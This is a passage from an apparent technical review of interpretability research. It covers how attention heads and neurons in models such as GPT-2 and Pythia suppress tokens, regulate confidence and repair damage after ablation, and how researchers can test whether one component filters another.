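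Two components can also write opposed vectors when neither has made a mistake. Lv and colleagues point out that to turn $x$ into $y$, a component has to write $y - x$, because $x$ is already in the residual stream. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, $y - x$ has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with $x$. A layer that replaces "France" with "Paris" therefore writes a vector that partly opposes the one that supplied "France", even though the model needed "France" to find the answer.

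Layers may also overshoot. Normalisation removes the residual stream's overall size from each layer's input, so one layer might write too much and the next might correct it. Patrawala and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, partly because the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place normalisation differently.

To show that the opposition removes wrong tokens, researchers would have to identify what a layer cancels, prevent the cancellation and check whether particular wrong tokens become more likely. They couldn't do this in GPT-2, which lacks the effect, so GPT-2's copy-suppression heads must be a separate phenomenon. A single head can oppose an earlier one without affecting the average similarity of whole layers.

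### Neurons that lower whole groups of tokens

Some neurons in GPT-2 lower the logits of particular tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which logits the neuron changes.

Some neurons, called prediction neurons, raise the logits of a recognisable group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group instead. For example, one suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket.

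Prediction neurons become more and more common from about halfway through the model. In the last layers, suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. All five copies show this pattern, as do five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before a year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if these neurons filtered out tokens that don't belong.

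Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a token from the group is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons for the same group, each with its own errors, could together estimate how likely the next token is to be a year. This resembles the overconfidence explanation for copy suppression. But the evidence comes from weights and activations, so it doesn't show how much the suppression improves predictions.

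Suppression neurons are also less selective than copy-suppression heads, because a neuron's output direction is fixed. If a neuron lowers the logits of all years by about the same amount, it can make "1970" less likely relative to "the" but can't help the model choose between "1970" and "1971".

### Neurons that change confidence in everything

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, 23.945, with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on any logit. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. When they increased its activation, the model's predictions became less certain, but their order hardly changed. They call these entropy neurons. Another neuron writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes predictions more certain.

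*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those dimensions, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But their output makes the residual stream larger, and the final LayerNorm divides by its size, which scales down what other components wrote.

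Suppose the stream is $s$ before an entropy neuron adds $n$, and $W_U n$ is close to zero. Leaving out LayerNorm's constants, the logits change from $W_U s/\sigma$ to

$$\frac{W_U(s+n)}{\sigma'} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} \cdot \frac{W_U s}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations before and after. Every logit is multiplied by the same number. If $n$ doubles the standard deviation, all logits are halved.

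This example uses invented numbers to compare halving every logit with subtracting from one token's logit. The right answer is Paris, but the model gives France a much higher logit.

| | France | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Original probabilities | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Probabilities after halving all logits | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probabilities after subtracting 2.5 from France | 35% | 57% | 8% |

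Halving the logits reduces the loss from 2.14 to 1.41, but France remains the top prediction. The probability of Rome, another wrong answer, also rises. If Paris had been the top prediction with a logit of 4 and France had had a logit of 2, halving would have raised the loss from 0.14 to 0.41. An entropy neuron can soften a wrong promotion, but it would soften a correct one in the same way.

To confirm that the effect goes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced individual neurons' activations with their averages, once letting LayerNorm's scale adjust and once freezing it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference to the change in loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect and sometimes most of it. Direct logit attribution also freezes the scale, so it would miss most of what these neurons do. The researchers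 also found entropy neurons in other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

They also studied what the neurons do on ordinary text, which the earlier experiment with forced activations had not shown. Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

This neuron responds to induction heads, which can promote the next token of a repeated passage very strongly. The researchers repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy. The entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. They then made induction head 5.1 attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches it off, and the neuron's activation dropped considerably. Switching off heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought the activation close to its level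 on the first copy. The neuron therefore limits how strongly these heads promote a token, whether or not that token is right.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In Pythia-410m, neuron 23.417 pushes uncertain predictions towards the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. It does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, apparently because the model otherwise gives common tokens too much probability.

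### Losing confidence in a correct fact

The last layer of GPT-2 Small also makes correct answers less likely when the model recalls facts. Lv and colleagues measured the probability of the right capital after each layer and found that it rises until late in the model, then drops sharply.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative heads from the name-completion task, are not the main cause. Replacing what these heads write about the country with an average let the country's own name recover somewhat, but hardly changed the probability of the capital. We would expect this from copy suppression, because the prompt contains the country but not the capital.

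Lv and colleagues instead trace the drop to two effects in the last layer:

- Most attention heads attend to the first token of the text, and some of them then write in favour of common tokens such as "the" and "and". Making the heads attend only to the final position raised the capital's probability after the attention step from 13% to 32%.
- The MLP layer adds a nearly constant vector that resembles the average unembedding vector, weighted by how common each token is. The researchers countered this by subtracting the constant.

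Together, the two changes raised the capital's final probability from 5.5% to 25.9%.

The role of the attention heads is a little surprising, because attending to the first token is usually thought to switch a head off. Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head in GPT-2 Medium writes an output about 19 times smaller from that token than from others. They also found neurons that seem to switch heads off by making them attend to it. But many small outputs can add up, and the last layer of GPT-2 Small may not be typical.

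Lv and colleagues interpret the drop as protection against overconfidence. Their experiments measure only the probability of the right answer, so they show how much the protection lowers that probability but not how much it reduces confidence in wrong answers. Testing that would require making the same changes on prompts where the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability. The capital is also not the only good continuation. "The capital of France is" can continue with "a" or "not", and a prompt with no examples of the task doesn't rule these out.

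The explanation for the MLP layer is also uncertain. The researchers call it anecdotal, because they could test it only in GPT-2 models. In the medium and large versions, the constant vector points away from the answer and towards the average token, but this pattern is weak in GPT-2 Small.

The last layer of OPT-1.3B, a model from another family, also lowers the right answer's score. In Llama-2-7B, the final MLP layer lowers it too, but the last layer's attention heads raise it. Only one of those heads attends mainly to the first token.

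## What ablating a head reveals about the components that oppose it

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" almost as strongly without its three name movers, the heads that most promote that name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's average lead over the repeated name fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29.

The same thing happens with smaller components. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and removed the 4, 16 or 64 neurons and attention channels that added most to the predicted token's logit. The logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, though it would have fallen by the full sum if everything else had stayed the same.

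When researchers ablate a component, the rest of the model makes up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. It can also help researchers locate filters, because a component that adds to the answer's lead after an ablation may have been reducing that lead beforehand.

### Two explanations for the missing damage

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP layers that erase part of the top token's score. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair to the final normalisation and to a small set of late neurons that oppose an earlier head. These neurons oppose the head less when it is ablated, an effect they called anti-erasure. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad,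 Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

Normalisation can offset the damage from an ablation even if no other component changes its output. Removing a large output usually shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and scales up what the other components wrote. If the divisor falls by 10%, a lead of 2 logits for "Mary" becomes about 2.2.

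The rest of the repair has two possible explanations. A filter may have less to cancel and relax, or a dormant backup may take over. This example with invented numbers shows contributions to the lead of "Mary" over "John":

| Component | Normal run | Head removed, filter relaxes | Head removed, backup takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | +1 |
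| Everything else | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the head should lower the lead by 3, but the lead falls by only 2 whether a filter stops subtracting or a backup starts contributing. The final answer therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but the normal run can help, because a filter already lowers the lead there and a backup contributes nothing. Weakening the head gradually can also help. A filter that subtracts a third of whatever the head writes will subtract proportionally less, while a dormant backup might do nothing until the loss reaches some threshold.

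### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues tested for a gradual response in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True" for a true statement) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

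The first step was to look for the neurons that carry the answer. Llama had one, and each of the other models had two. Replacing the activations of these core neurons with their values on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the score.

The researchers then varied the size of the replacement. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a)$$

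A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner statement's value.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component supports the right answer. They replaced that component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core neurons had received the same dose, and recorded how far the score fell. For most components they tested, this contribution $E$ followed a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

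$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core neurons carry no information about the answer. The slope $\gamma$ measures how that contribution changes with the core neurons' signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

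Neuron 8972 in layer 23 of Llama has a constant of −0.015 and a slope of −0.032. It therefore lowers the right answer's lead by 0.047 logits in the normal model (a dose of 1) and by 0.015 at a dose of 0, and raises it by 0.017 at a dose of −1. These effects are tiny, but a counterweight in Gemma has a much larger one. With the core neurons at a dose of −1, removing the counterweight's response cuts the remaining score by 31% on true statements and 22% on false ones.

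The researchers used only the weights to list components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 listed components that come after a core neuron, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but a list chosen another way could give a different ratio.

The researchers tested the lines by fitting them to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicting the results at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is evidence against the idea that the components stay inactive until a threshold, though another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Past −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

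Components whose input weights align closely with a core neuron's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the component's ordinary effect on the answer about as well as it predicts the slope.

A counterweight can act more like a backup that is always slightly active than like a filter that relaxes. Neuron 1390 in layer 20 of Llama has a constant of +0.006 and a slope of −0.004, so it adds 0.002 to the right answer's lead in the normal model and 0.010 at a dose of −1. It supports the answer throughout, and does so more strongly when the core neuron is weakened.

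#### What ordinary ablation does

Setting a neuron to some value $v$ also amounts to giving it a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{(a + a') - 2v}{a' - a}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so lower activation indicates "false". Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 on both statements, which is 5 below their mean and so sends an exaggerated "false" signal. Counting a push toward the correct answer as positive, the dose is −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one. Mean ablation would set the activation to 5 on both, which removes the signal.

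Even mean ablation gives uneven doses in practice, because the dose is large whenever the two activations are close together. In GPT-2 Small, the dose falls outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs when name mover head 9.6 is mean-ablated, and for 8% when head 9.9 is. Ablating the same head by different methods can therefore produce different amounts of repair even if the later components follow the same rule.

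The evidence is not enough to support Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation, the release of counterweights already at work in the normal model. Many ordinary ablations deliver doses at which the straight line fails, and most of the experiments use one task. The researchers also accept that a component could be inactive in the normal model and switch on only after an ablation.

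### Counterweights in the name-completion circuit

The same experiment on GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit is a better test, because Wang and colleagues had already chosen the heads and described their roles. Ahmad and colleagues paired prompts in which the two names swap places and varied the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and can respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes:

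| Head | Role | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 |

(*Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists 11.6 as a backup, though it isn't among the eight in the full text of *Interpretability in the Wild*.)

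Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope. Its contribution rises by about 1.8 logits as the dose goes from 1 to −1. Copy suppression would produce this response, since the head lowers the logit for "Mary" to the extent that earlier heads have predicted it.

The other negative name mover, 11.10, responded nonlinearly. It receives much of the core signal through head 10.7, whose own response had masked most of 11.10's. When the researchers also controlled 10.7, 11.10's response became linear, and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

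No head outside the later layers met the test, as expected. But the count of seven depends on the method of analysis. When the normal run was left out of the fit, two of the later heads failed and one earlier head passed, even though the intervention can't affect it. With a different reference for measuring each head's contribution, all ten later heads passed.

### Whether normalisation matters

Ahmad and colleagues also found a much smaller role for normalisation than the 2024 work on self-repair had suggested. They examined one strong counterweight in each of three models and calculated that the final normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of its response. In all three models, the counterweight's contribution changed from harmful to helpful, which rescaling by a positive number can't cause.

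These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another prompt doesn't delete anything, so the residual stream need not shrink, and at high doses it sometimes grew. The researchers say their result doesn't apply to deletion, where normalisation still needs to be controlled for.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers with the normalisation scale frozen, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their importance, so normalisation accounts for some of the increase but not most of it. Oskin found that normalisation can also distort measurements of the damage caused by deletion. In the released GPT-2, the raw logit changed in the opposite direction to the one the attributions predicted. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the difference between the predicted token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens.

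### Finding the heads that take over

A perfect backup has no effect in the normal model, so removing it alone can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues look for heads that become more important after a known set of heads, $S$, has gone. For each candidate head $u$, they compute

$$\text{score}(u) = M(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - M(u)$$

where $M$ measures how much removing $u$ changes the model's predicted probabilities. It covers the whole vocabulary, so the score doesn't depend on knowing the right answer.

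They tested the score on the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified, with the three name movers as $S$. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 if heads were ranked at random.

| How the method ranks heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the normal model | 0.603 |
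| Best of the other scores computed on the normal model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers have gone | 0.758 |
| Increase from the first case to the third | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads, chosen because they did similar damage, gave an average AUC of only 0.40. So the backups stand out because the name movers are missing, rather than because the model is damaged. Some other heads still rank above backups near the top of the list. Average precision, which is sensitive to such heads, was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first.

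A ranking doesn't show that these heads repair anything, so the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond. The right name's lead fell by another 0.57 logits. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot. The responses of these heads therefore account for much of the repair.

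But the backups are already active in the normal model, where together they add 0.57 logits to the right name's lead. This rises to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. The backups' contribution also grows with the number of name movers removed, as we would expect if they follow sloping lines like those in the previous table, where four of the eight appear. So in GPT-2 Small, the difference between a counterweight that relaxes and a backup that takes over is partly a matter of description, because a head with a small positive contribution and a negative slope can be called either.

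Two backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, don't fit this account. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before name mover 10.0, so removing those name movers can't change what the two backups write. The backups can become more important only because of what happens after them. For example, their output may count for more when the final scale changes, or when head 10.7 subtracts less.

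The score is also poorly suited to finding filters. Head 10.7 supplies a large part of the repair by suppressing less, but removing a head that does less usually has a smaller effect, so its score would tend to be low or negative. A search only for heads that grow more important would therefore miss the copy-suppression heads.

The evidence from these other tests is weaker. In 12 tests on four kinds of head, including induction heads, the score agreed in direction with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads found by the method helped to complete a circuit better than random heads did, but in three of those models they did no better than the next-strongest induction heads.

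### An account of the repair

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures how much of the repair comes from relaxing filters. It uses the name-completion task and zero-ablates the heads that add most to the right name's lead over the wrong one, which it calls retrieval heads. The damage that reaches the output is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- $H$, the harm, is the fall in the right name's lead.
- $D$, the deficit, is what the ablated heads contributed directly in the normal run.
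- $R$, the release, is the amount by which copy-suppression heads lower the lead less than before.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and the MLP layers.
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from release and 0.51 from the backup response, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. In the normal run, the copy-suppression heads had lowered the right name's lead by 0.41 logits, about 9% of the total, so a release of 0.32 means that over three quarters of their suppression disappeared. When the researchers removed 20 or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

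The equation always balances because $N$ covers whatever the other terms leave out. It sorts the repair by where it appears in the final sum but doesn't show what caused it. Opposing changes can also cancel within the backup response, $B$. If one head adds 1 logit and another subtracts 0.9, $B$ is only 0.1.

To find out what the later heads respond to, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads in several Pythia models, and left it in place for the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, so they respond to the retrieval signal itself. The backup heads did not increase their contribution, although they had after a full ablation, so they must be responding to some wider change in the model. The two kinds of repair therefore have different causes, even though the heads' contribution rises in both.

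### Less suppression in larger models

Standing suppression is the amount by which copy-suppression heads lower the right name's lead before anything is ablated. It is about 1.1 logits (25% of the lead) in Pythia-410m and 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12b, so the larger model has much less suppression to release.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares the effect of similar damage in six Pythia models. All values in the table are in logits:

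| Model | Deficit | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

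The three smaller models repair all the damage and end up with a slightly larger lead than before. The three larger ones repair a third to a half of it. But release doesn't fall steadily with size, and it is close to zero in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads do nearly all the repair. In the 1B model, a single head accounts for at least 90% of the positive response from those heads.

The suppression measurements cover the two heads in each model whose weights best match the patterns of copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues suggested that larger models spread suppression over more heads. If so, these two heads would capture a smaller share of it in the 12B model, and the true fall would be smaller than the measured fall from 25% to 5%.

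The other heads can also still be responding when their net response is small. In the 12B model, they added only 0.07 logits overall, but when the researchers held 34 of the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, the harm grew by 0.30. Some heads in the larger model still reduce the harm, but other changes may cancel much of what they add.

The pattern matters for compression, which often stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. When the researchers rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, 55% of the loss in those heads' contributions reached the output in Pythia-410m, compared with 91% in Pythia-12b. In OPT, another family of models, the share rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a large one.

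#### The overshoot hypothesis

The researchers suggest that small models need more suppression because their earlier layers push the answer too far. To check this, they applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's average lead rose above its final value and then fell, which the researchers call an overshoot. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the lead was greatest after the last layer.

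In the four models followed through training, overshoot and standing suppression often rose together, and where one stayed small, the other did too. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct the overshoot, but it is only an association.

The early layers may not push the answer too far in general. When the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, instead of with the other name, its average lead peaked at the final layer in all six models. Part of the fall in its lead over the other name comes from how they normalise the intermediate layers. The 1B and 1.4B models also fit the hypothesis poorly, because they overshoot but their suppression barely weakens after an ablation.

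### How much of a model opposes its own prediction

Copy-suppression heads are a small part of the opposition in a normal run. In 18 models, Oskin split the predicted token's logit into contributions from individual neurons and attention channels. The negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total.

The abstract of *Through the Looking Glass* describes the negative contributions as seven times the mass "carrying" the prediction. If the net total is 1 and the negative contributions add up to 7, the positive ones must add up to 8, so the two are nearly equal in size. The abstract is easy to misread as saying that the negative contributions are seven times the positive ones, but that would give the token a negative score.

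Oskin found little sign that all this opposition is filtering. The negative contributions are spread thinly over a large part of each model. In Oskin's interpretation, most of them come from the model moving and reorganising information in the residual stream, and they affect the logits only as a by-product.

To look for components that reject a particular token, Oskin collected pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. Each passage then has a winning token and a plausible loser. The model's total contribution to the loser was positive in at least 95% of pairs, whereas filtering would be expected to make it negative, or at least unusually low. The loser kept 58 to 73% of the support it had in the passage where it won, and the winner received more.

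Removing the eight components that most lowered the losing token made that token the top prediction in 8 to 26% of pairs. But these components also lowered other tokens, and the losing token faced no more opposition than any other. In these models, one candidate seems to win mainly by outweighing the other.

This doesn't rule out copy suppression, which applies to tokens that already appear in the text. The losing tokens in these pairs weren't chosen for having appeared earlier, so a copy-suppression head would have nothing to attend to for many of them. Oskin also counted each head's channels separately, so a head that lowers a token slightly through each of many channels would be hard to find among the eight strongest.

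## How to test whether one component filters another

Showing that component B filters component A requires evidence that A raises the score of a wrong token, that B lowers it in response to A, and that the token becomes more likely when B can't respond. A negative score for a wrong token isn't enough to make B a filter, because most of the opposition to a predicted token that Oskin measured seems to be a by-product of components doing other things. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small comes closest to meeting these three conditions.

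The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" can illustrate the tests, again with invented numbers. A adds 2.5 to the logit of "France", B subtracts 2.5, and the other components leave it at zero.

### Finding a candidate pair

One prompt is weak evidence about either component, so researchers should run the model on ordinary text and use direct logit attribution to find where A raises the logits of country names relative to other tokens. These promotions are spurious only where a country is not the right next word. A's scores should also change when the input is unrelated text. If they don't, they may reflect an output that later layers erase, as with head 0.2 in gelu-4l.

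B should then lower the same names in the same places. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that B responds to A, since both might respond separately to the words "Eiffel Tower".

### Changing what B receives from A

Path patching can separate these explanations. The researcher replaces A's output in B's input with A's output from a prompt where it doesn't raise "France", and leaves everything else as it was. B still has access to "Eiffel Tower", so any change in what it writes must come from A. Repeating this with A's signal at half strength shows whether the response is graded:

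| A's signal in B's input | What a filter writes to "France" | What a fixed bias writes to "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Half | −1.45 | −2.5 |
| None | −0.4 | −2.5 |

In the middle column, 2.1 of the 2.5 depends on A and the other 0.4 does not. If $s$ is the strength of A's signal, B writes $-0.4 - 2.1s$, which is a straight line like the ones Ahmad and colleagues fitted to counterweights. The half-strength run matters because removing a signal completely can put B in a state that never occurs in normal use.

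In the last column, B offsets A's mistake on this prompt but does not filter A, because B would lower "France" just as much if A had written nothing.

The two cases also differ when the researcher removes A from the whole model. If B is a filter, it stops subtracting most of its 2.5, which is a form of self-repair, and the logit of "France" falls only from 0 to −0.4. If B is a fixed bias, the logit falls to −2.5.

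Removing A and B separately and together gives another measure of the dependence. If $L$ is the logit of "France", the interaction is

$$L(\text{both present}) - L(\text{A removed}) - L(\text{B removed}) + L(\text{both removed})$$

For the filter, the interaction is 0 + 0.4 − 2.5 + 0 = −2.1, which is the part of B's output that depends on A. For the fixed bias, it is 0 + 2.5 − 2.5 + 0 = 0. A third component that responds to both A and B could also produce an interaction, so this calculation can't replace path patching.

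*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever researchers patch several components at once, the result includes interaction terms for pairs and larger groups of components. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

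McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small's two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, by adding different amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the residual stream from which the negative heads compute their queries. The more they added, the more strongly the negative heads attended to "Mary". This happened whether or not they froze the normalisation, and also when they added only the part of the output that directly raises Mary's logit.

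However, "Mary" is the right answer in that task, so the experiment shows that the negative heads respond to a name mover, but not that they undo another head's promotion of a wrong token. The evidence that head 10.7 lowers wrong tokens comes from web text, where the researchers did not trace each promotion to particular heads.

### Predicting the link from the weights

If B really reads what A writes, their weights should reflect this. Suppose that A writes along $w_A$ and B is an MLP neuron. The link from A through B to "France" is then roughly proportional to

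$$(w_A \cdot w_{\text{in},B})\,(w_{\text{out},B} \cdot u_{\text{France}})$$

A negative product predicts that B lowers "France" more when A writes more, if a larger input raises B's activation. That condition can fail in many newer models, where a second set of weights gates each neuron. Oskin found that nearly half the components that carry a prediction in such models have negative activations, which reverse the effect of their output weights. This is one reason to be careful about predicting a link's direction from weights alone. The alignment score that Ahmad and colleagues used predicts only the link's size.

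McDougall and colleagues could also predict the direction of the effect for attention heads. They multiplied each name mover's OV matrix by the QK matrix of each later head and tested the result on 141 names. The weights imply that when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers should therefore weaken the suppression and strengthen the backups, which is what researchers observe.

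### Blocking B

The next test is to hold B at the output it produces without A's signal and let later components respond normally. In the example, the logit of "France" rises by 2.1. Given the logits for Paris and Rome from the first section (2.5 and 1), the probability of "France" rises from 6% to 35%.

A real model may have a second filter that hides this effect. When head 10.7 doesn't suppress a token, the token is still strongly predicted when head 11.10 reads the residual stream, so head 11.10 often suppresses it instead. If blocking B changes little, the researcher should hold later candidate filters at their normal outputs and repeat the test.

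These tests also need matched controls, such as other components from B's layer with outputs of similar size. If replacing A's signal also changes their contributions to the "France" logit by about 2, the result is weak evidence that B in particular filters A. The researcher should choose the candidates and controls on one set of prompts and test them on another, because a component picked for its large effect will often have a smaller one on new data.

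### Choices that can hide a filter

A metric that compares only two tokens, such as the logit difference in the name-completion task, misses anything that moves both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a single logit has the opposite problem, because it picks up components that raise many tokens together. If a component barely changes the logit difference but changes the model's full set of probabilities, the logit difference is missing part of its effect. Researchers can check for these problems by measuring KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and reporting each logit relative to the average logit.

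Measuring probability can also miss a filter. Restoring a negative head's output in a corrupted run should make the original right answer less likely, but if that answer's probability is already close to zero, it can barely fall. This is why Zhang and Nanda missed one of GPT-2 Small's negative heads when they measured probability. The probability could fall by at most 3 percentage points when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, and it was only 0.05% to begin with when the prompt used three unrelated names.

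If every prompt comes from one template, such as one ending in "is in the city of", B might be responding to those words and not to A. A result that disappears or changes sign on prompts with different wording is a sign of this error. Researchers can check for it by adding prompts where A is active without the phrase and prompts where the phrase appears but A is inactive.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives an example from in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. Head 11.4 lowers the right answer's logit on two tasks that follow a rule, but it supports the right answer on antonyms, where removing the head lowers that logit. Someone who tested only the rule tasks would have described the head as a suppressor.

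The same experiment separates where the head attends from what it reads. Shuffling the value vectors among the attended positions, while keeping the attention weights fixed, made the suppression much weaker. The suppression therefore depends on which content the head reads at each position as well as on the attention pattern.

A search that keeps only components with positive effects can miss negative heads, as McDougall and colleagues warn. The search may have missed them if the resulting circuit performs as well as the full model but responds differently to ablations, as the 13-head version of the name-completion circuit does. Ranking components by the absolute size of their effects helps include negative heads.

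**Gradient scores.** Ablating every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient:

$$\text{effect of replacing } c \text{ with } c' \approx \nabla_c L \cdot (c' - c)$$

The gradient adds up the component's effects along every route to the output. In the example, A's direct route contributes +2.5 to "France" and the route through B contributes −2.1, so A's total score is 0.4. Averaging over prompts can also hide B's effect. If B helps the right answer by 2.5 logits on half the prompts and hurts it by 2.5 on the rest, its average score is zero.

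Positive and negative contributions can largely cancel when they are added together. Researchers can expose this by scoring each route and each kind of prompt separately, then checking the largest results with real ablations. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, Oskin found that about a dozen earlier components account for 90% of a unit's net input, but it takes many thousands to reach 90% when contributions are counted by absolute size.

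The measured effect of ablating B depends on the type of ablation. Suppose A is active in half of the reference prompts, so B writes −1.45 to the logit of "France" on average. Zero-ablating B then raises that logit by 2.5, mean ablation raises it by 1.05, and replacing B's output with its output from a prompt without A's signal raises it by 2.1. If A were active in every reference prompt, B's average would be −2.5 and mean ablation would have no effect.

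The direction of patching also matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that putting a corrupted activation into a clean run measures a component's own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run leaves out the interaction. They ranked GPT-2 Small's heads on the name-completion task both ways. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15.

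Either ranking can understate a head's role. Backup name movers score low when the interaction is included, and duplicate-token and previous-token heads score close to zero when it is left out. Researchers can look for such cases by patching in both directions and trying several comparison prompts.

### Why B attends where it does

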